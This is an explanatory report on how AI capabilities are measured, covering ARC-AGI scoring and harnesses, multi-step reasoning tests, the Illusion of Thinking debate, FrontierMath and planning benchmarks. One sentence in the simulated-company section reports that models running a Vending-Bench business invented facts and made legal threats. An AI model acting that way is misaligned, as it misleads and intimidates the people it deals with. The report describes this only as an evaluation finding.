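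The best-supported result is that imitation training on mathematics damaged other abilities. There is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere, with moderate gains in science and programming. The controlled experiment used only one base model, with 14 billion parameters, but in the wider set of more than 20 models, models trained by reinforcement learning also transferred more than those trained by imitation, across sizes and model families. A rising mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to performance on other tasks unless the developer also discloses how it trained the model.

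### Chollet's definition and the first two ARC tests

The approach of giving a model new tasks with few or no examples is most associated with the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires skills, whereas most tests judge how skilled it already is. If one learner passes a driving test after ten lessons and another after 500, they have shown the same skill, but we would expect the first to learn to ride a motorcycle faster. Developers can make a system skilled at a known task with enough practice data, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system will handle an unfamiliar one.

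Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark series puts this into practice. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another, so knowing many facts should not help.

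The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year, a competition entry reached 53.5% by training briefly on each task's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models then also did well.

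ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the first version, but its rules take more steps. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first version. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Neither test now distinguishes the leading models well.

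### How a game in ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, describes the format. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The model is essentially told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it.

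One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player would start by pressing a key to see what moves. The first level of each game is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier with new rules. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played tu93 in a setup that let it write its own software, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols move.

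To test for novelty, the designers checked whether a single program that played two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. If so, the games had too much in common.

To set a human baseline, the foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people completed each one on their first attempt, not that a typical person can solve them all.

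The scoring counts actions. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it (the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished). If the model finishes in a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the test stops a model at five times the human count. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

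Here is an invented result for one game:

| Level | Human actions | Model actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 25% | 1/15 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The total is about 34%, although the model finished four of the five levels. Scoring each level separately keeps the long ones from outweighing the rest. In the real game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five.

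The squared penalty is meant to discourage blind search. A 2025 preview with a handful of games ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used action counts only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winner, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. It explored efficiently but started with very little knowledge, so its score was poor evidence of transfer.

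This scheme counts only moves in the game, so thinking doesn't lower the score. That fits Chollet's definition, which treats experience of the new task as the scarce resource. But the computing needed for a high score can be very expensive.

### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, though the exact figures depend on the version of the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, measured against the second-best of the ten people. The foundation then adopted a slightly easier baseline, and its April paper reports 0.50% for the same model.

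Scores stayed low through the spring. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Then they rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness | 38.3% |
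| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The two Astra scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them does not show progress over time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

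If a model discovers a rule on level 2 of a game but has lost it by level 5, it has to use more actions to find it again. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI had made this argument before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on a harness that did not retain its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the new score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but that general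 settings available to every customer were fair if the company reported them and their cost.

Letting a model keep its reasoning seems fair, because the people who set the human baseline could remember the previous level. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because it gives each model the same limited memory. A tracker should not mix scores from the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score still rose greatly, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

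OpenAI concludes from the 99.9% that Astra has saturated the benchmark, and ARC Prize largely agrees about the result. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

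The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards AGI but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most of the real world, the games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. The cost is another reason for caution. If the $26,098 paid for one pass through the 55 games in the test set, each game cost about $475, compared with roughly $13 for a human player before bonuses.

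### When developers train for the format

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing the hidden tasks. It can have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden tasks are then technically new but very similar to ones the model has practised. The score still measures transfer, but only to tasks much like those in training, so it loses most of its value for predicting performance on other kinds of work.

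The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, perhaps unintentionally. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as numbers, it noticed that the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model's training data must have included plenty of ARC material.

ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against preparation for the test, since only 25 of its 135 games are public and the hidden ones are harder and deliberately different. An experiment at Duke University suggests that this works against the crudest kind of preparation. Researchers built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. But Astra's scores come from the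 55 "semi-private" games, which pass through the developers' own servers during testing, so there is a small risk of leaks. The developers also have a stake in the outcome. Five AI laboratories sponsored work on the benchmark, and ARC Prize has set up an academic panel to audit its testing.

The most useful evidence about training for the format comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that on Witness it improved far less and statistically tied with two other models, at 43.4. In a puzzle built on common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of that type, although his test can't show what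 Anthropic trained on. Opus 5 was also developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public.

Someone tracking transfer can look for the same signs in other models:

- **Compare gains across formats.** If a model improves greatly on a famous benchmark and only slightly on a private one that should need the same ability, the difference is probably preparation. This is the best check available from outside, and it would be well worth running on Astra.
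- **Look for knowledge the test did not supply,** such as Gemini's colour codes.
- **Give most weight to a format's first results.** Models finished before the format was public could not have practised it. The cost is that these scores may all be close to zero, as they were in March.
- **Check how much the model explores.** The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows a game, as well as the fewest that any newcomer took on each level. The gap between the two is roughly the price of learning the rules. A model that regularly plays with less exploration than the best newcomers may be recognising the type of game, though it may also just be good at guessing.

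This distinction doesn't matter to the furniture maker. If training on 50 accounting packages lets a model handle a 51st, the model can do the furniture maker's books. The distinction matters to someone who wants to use that success to predict how well the model will handle payroll, or a job that nobody has thought to train it for.

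## Measuring multi-step reasoning

Tests of multi-step reasoning are meant to show how many steps in a row a model can complete, and why it fails when it does. For example, a model that can use a new accounting package still has to complete the September close. That might take two hundred actions, and one incorrect entry can make the accounts wrong.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. To find the length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate s, set p^n = s and take logarithms:

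n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 13% chance of completing two hundred steps without a mistake, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an 82% chance.

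A test of single steps would hardly show this improvement. On 200 separate questions, the weaker model would make about two mistakes and the stronger one usually none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short-task benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the tasks that models can finish are getting much longer.

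### Self-correction and clustered errors

The formula doesn't account for the model correcting its own mistakes. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the 50% length rises from 69 to 693 steps. In the furniture maker's bank reconciliation, the model can catch some mistakes because an overlooked payment leaves the two balances unequal. That check won't reveal a timber bill recorded in the wrong expense account, because the ledger still balances.

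Errors can also cluster. Here are three invented models that each get 99% of steps right on average, over chains of 100 steps:

| Pattern of mistakes | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| A 1% chance of error on every step, independently | 37% |
| One chain in 100 is wrong from start to finish, and the rest are perfect | 99% |
| Every chain has one step that the model always gets wrong | 0% |

Real models sometimes resemble the last row. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a single row swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* gave the models the solution method and asked for each move in a separate request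 that showed only the current position.

On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less on every step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but went wrong more than half the time on a few. The difference matters because a common remedy is to ask for each step repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead. If the attempts are independent and there are only two possible answers, this cuts an 8% error rate to about 0.07% but raises a 60% error rate to 77%.

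With this kind of voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping in every run with 14 pieces a side and in 96% of runs with 16, but never with 15. When the researchers also had it work out several moves ahead at the difficult points, it solved the puzzle with 15 every time. Other models had trouble at different steps, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone. Voting works much better on Tower of Hanoi, where Meyerson and colleagues used it in 2025 to complete about a million steps without an error.

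### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that measures only execution, the carrying out of steps that someone else has chosen. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18. The model needs no planning or outside knowledge because it is given the words to look up and the numbers to add.

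In the first experiment, models received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. Almost all were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. Reaching 50% at turn 15 implies an average of roughly 95.5% per turn, so per-turn accuracy must have dropped.

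The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. When they corrected every answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. A model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate despite both, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

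The researchers also measured the longest list each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up lists of more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
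| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The per-step rates at the top and bottom of this table differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's.

The task is an imperfect test of chained reasoning. Numbers can be added in any order, so in the single-turn version a model could split the list into parts, and later steps would not strictly depend on earlier ones. Irie and Lake's definition of multi-step reasoning also includes finding the simpler sub-problems, which this design deliberately removes. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

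### Choices in building a test

To measure how the number of steps affects performance, a tester has to add steps without making each one harder. Ordinary mathematics questions are poorly suited to this because harder questions usually have both more steps and more difficult steps, and a clever solver may find a shortcut.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) presents a test designed to avoid these problems. A hidden formula contains many terms, and each term is true when three particular switches out of twelve are on. Each row of data shows the switch settings, which terms count in that row, and a label that is 1 if an odd number of those terms are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows, and must name the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. If two known terms are true in a row labelled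 1, the new term must also be true, because otherwise the count would be even. Repeating this for the other rows narrows down the three switches. As the list of known terms grows, the model has more to take into account, but the inference stays the same.

Testers can also check whether a model has memorised a question by changing its surface details but not the reasoning it requires. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. They also added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted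 the five. Remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65%. The scores are for 2024 models, not current ones, but the method takes little effort and works for other subjects. A tester could change the amounts in the furniture maker's ledger, or mention that the cheque to the timber yard was written in blue ink.

If the tester scores only the final answer, a model that goes wrong on step 3 gets the same zero as one that goes wrong on step 197. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that many researchers now score the steps as well. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If a model misreads the ledger balance as £20,510 and then correctly subtracts the £50 bank fee, the subtraction is right but the balance is wrong, so scoring both shows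 where the error occurred.

Step scores need a clear definition of a correct step, which is easy to give for a puzzle but hard for a job that people can do in several ways. Chen and colleagues also warn that developers use similar step scores in training. If the training and the test use the same mistaken definition of progress, the scores will rise without the ability improving.

Finally, a test can allow or forbid written reasoning and tools, and these rules can matter more than the choice of model. In Koplow and colleagues' test, both models below could reason at length before answering:

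| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors.)

The researchers checked whether code helped because writing it improved the models' reasoning. They took two smaller models that had just solved a step with a program, stopped them from running more code, and gave them data for the next step. Both scored about as well as guessing, even though the working program was still in their context. For those models, at least, the difficulty was in carrying out the method.

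A tracker who wants to forecast office work should allow tools, because the furniture maker would allow them. A test without tools better shows what the model can do on its own and how well it handles tasks that are hard to turn into a program. The tracker should report scores with and without tools as separate series.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The most disputed experiment on chain length also came from Apple, and several of the same people worked on it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, while human contestants did better. This suggested that the older questions were in the models' training data, so the researchers used puzzles, which they could make larger without changing the rules.

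"The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested language models on four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Most of the experiments compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that write out long reasoning before answering with versions that don't. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size, using up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move.

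The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium ones. Both versions fell to about zero accuracy on large puzzles. As puzzles approached the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

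Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the design caused much of this collapse. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The boat held three people, so at most five pairs could cross, but the models received zeros for failing to solve puzzles with six or more.

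Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is far below the limit, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen suggests that models may stop early because they judge the answer to be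 getting too long. This fits some outputs he quotes, but it doesn't explain an illegal move around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues compare using programs to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student can work them out.

Compounding errors explain some of the remaining failures. If half of all attempts got past move 40, accuracy was about 98.3% per move, and the chance of completing all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle was about 1%. A score near zero at eight disks therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. It used a version of the puzzle with ten disks numbered in random order, so that models could not recite a familiar solution, and accuracy fell as expected if small random errors were accumulating.

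But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. A model with 98.3% accuracy per move would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Its first mistake also came earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

Failures on River Crossing are even harder to explain by the length of the solution. The puzzle with three pairs can be solved in only 11 crossings, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the puzzle. If they are right, the failure has more to do with transfer than with the number of steps. This is the result that the paper's critics have done least to answer.

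### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, so a sudden fall suggests pattern matching.

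That inference is weak for Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model with a steady accuracy of 99.9% per move would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

The automatic checks also need to be verified. As printed, the paper's program for Checkers Jumping lets a piece jump over any other piece, although the rules allow jumps only over pieces of the opposite colour. The worked example for a two-jug water puzzle stops one pour short of the target.

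Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest that models have improved a lot. The 2025 models were already failing at Checkers Jumping with four pieces a side (24 moves). GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 a side (323 moves) in 80% of runs when it was given the method and the work was split into separate requests. Splitting up the work accounts for much of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improvement in the model. Together with Koplow and colleagues' results, it suggests that models without tools still fail at long exact calculations, but at greater lengths than before, and that fairly simple software around the model can greatly increase the length it can handle.

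### FrontierMath from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, tests reasoning that involves difficult steps rather than many easy ones. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

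These two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions affect math benchmarks as well as coding ones. Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can reach, because it gets no credit for solving those problems correctly.

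The correction can't explain most of the rise, however. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty. Even if the leading model of 2025 had been right about every one of them, which is very unlikely, it would have deserved a score of only around half. Most of the improvement must be real, at least on problems of this kind.

The result is strong evidence that language models can sustain at least some long and difficult reasoning. It doesn't show how many steps they can sustain, because FrontierMath scores final answers and the number of steps wasn't controlled. It is also limited evidence about other subjects. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and nothing changes while the model works. The furniture maker's model, by contrast, has to find the meter reading, decide whether to trust it and remember it later. Huan and colleagues also found that gains from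 training on mathematics carry over unevenly.

Recent tests outside mathematics still show scores falling as chains get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, so the size of the drop depends partly on the harness.

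*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated scientific investigations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved most single questions and short investigations, but only 8 of the 14 investigations with eight stages. A program written to play well solved 13 of those 14. If the stages were independent, the model's result would imply about 93% accuracy per stage, though 14 trials are too few for a precise figure.

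Exploratory runs with 12 to 20 stages were harder for the model, possibly because it did not keep the readings that later stages required, however well it reasoned about each one. In all 32 failures, the model used up its whole budget. In 29 of them, it wrote fewer notes than its notebook could hold. In the other three, it filled the notebook only from turn 51 onwards, when the readings it needed had already dropped out of the text it could see.

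## Measuring long-term planning

A model can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps or took them in the wrong order. Tests of long-term planning are meant to measure whether a model looks ahead. Some testers give the model a problem with fixed rules and ask for a complete plan. Others put it in charge of a simulated company, where its earlier decisions continue to affect the business over a simulated year or more.

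### A plan for four blocks

Researchers in automated planning describe a problem by its states, actions and goal. A state is a list of everything that is true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal is true.

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose blocks A, B and D are on the table and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on D.

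| Step | Action | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | A, B and D on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put C on D | C on D, with A and B on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | C on D, A on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Put B on C | B on C on D, with A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C on D, with A in the hand |
| 6 | Put A on B | The finished tower |

A program can check any such plan. It keeps its own list of what is true, confirms the preconditions before each action, and checks at the end whether the goal holds. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at the first step, because C is on A.

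Order matters even in this small problem. A planner that starts with the first part of the goal can get A onto B in four actions, but then B can't move onto C because A is on top of it. Taking A off again and finishing the tower brings the total to 12 actions. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, including this one, while optimal planning accepts only the shortest, which takes six actions.

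### Disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) uses problems like these because earlier claims about planning by language models relied mostly on common-sense tasks. A model that plans a birthday party may just be recalling the many party plans on the web.

Blocksworld is common on the web too, so *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also tests models on a disguised version. In this version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". The new names don't change the structure of the solutions or affect a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 106 of 600 ordinary problems written in formal notation, but only 3 of the disguised ones.

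A year later, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). These problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared the same model with Fast Downward, a conventional planner, on disguised problems. Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. With one worked example, o1-preview solved 247 and took 82 seconds on average.

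Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight types used in an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

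| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

A general-purpose model has overtaken the best single planner on this set, though it used vastly more computing. Its lead depends on the type of problem. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. Using the best of the three conventional planners for each type would have solved at least 253 problems.

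Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other types from their structure despite the disguise, so its training could have helped with those. But its total fell by only seven on the four types it never recognised, from 141 to 134, and by the same amount on the four it did. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

A more serious concern is that some of the problems may require little planning. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method always works, though with the four blocks above it takes eight actions instead of six. A model that uses it doesn't have to search for a plan. It only has to keep track of hundreds of blocks without a mistake, which is closer to the execution task of Sinha and colleagues. Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a grid and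 can't pull them, has no such simple method. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This fits the idea that models are still weaker when they have to search, but two kinds of puzzle aren't enough to establish it.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separates the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of its wording by renaming the conditions in Blocksworld problems a few at a time, which leaves every solution unchanged. The share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% with no conditions renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible. Evidently, not every model's loss is as small as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

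They also found a quick way to rate a problem's difficulty before testing a model on it. An old planning formula counts the actions needed for each part of the goal separately, as though no action ever undid anything, and adds them up. For the four blocks, putting C on D takes two actions, B on C takes two, and A on B takes three because C has to come off A first. The total is seven, one more than the six actually needed, because the formula counts the lifting of C twice. On three types of problem, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by shortest plan. Those plans were at most 12 actions long, so the formula may do worse on problems as large as those that Corrêa and colleagues used. Still, a tester could use it to check that this year's problems are no easier than last year's.

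### Plans under many constraints

In formal planning tasks, the model receives every relevant fact at the start. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to look up the options itself as it plans multi-day trips and shopping lists of several products. Each choice must meet its own requirements, and all the choices together must stay within a limit on time or money.

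An invented purchase for the furniture maker shows why the second condition is harder. The workshop needs a saw, a sander and a dust extractor for no more than £900. The best-reviewed ones cost £420, £230 and £310, a total of £960. Switching to a £150 sander lowers the total to £880, but its outlet doesn't fit the extractor's hose. Switching to a £350 saw instead lowers the total to £890, and everything fits. A model that picks each item sensibly but never revises its choices will miss this answer, and a test that marked each choice separately would not detect that the first set is over budget.

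In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba reported that even leading models struggled, though newer models may well do better. The tasks are a good test of whether a model can gather information and reconcile many requirements. But a finished itinerary or basket can't show how the model would respond if the airline cancelled the flight.

### Running a simulated company

Simulated businesses make a model deal with the results of its own choices. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a vending-machine business. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *YC-Bench* that models in Vending-Bench got stuck in repetitive loops, invented facts and made legal threats. They add that feedback comes quickly, since a bad price shows up in the next day's sales.

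He and colleagues designed a test in which decisions take longer to have consequences. A model runs a simulated company with eight employees for a year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and decides when to move the clock forward. Each completed contract builds trust with one of six clients and slightly reduces the trust of the others. At full trust, a client's contracts need only half the work. A model that concentrates on one or two good clients early can therefore finish about twice as many contracts later, while one that spreads its effort across clients never gets the reduction.

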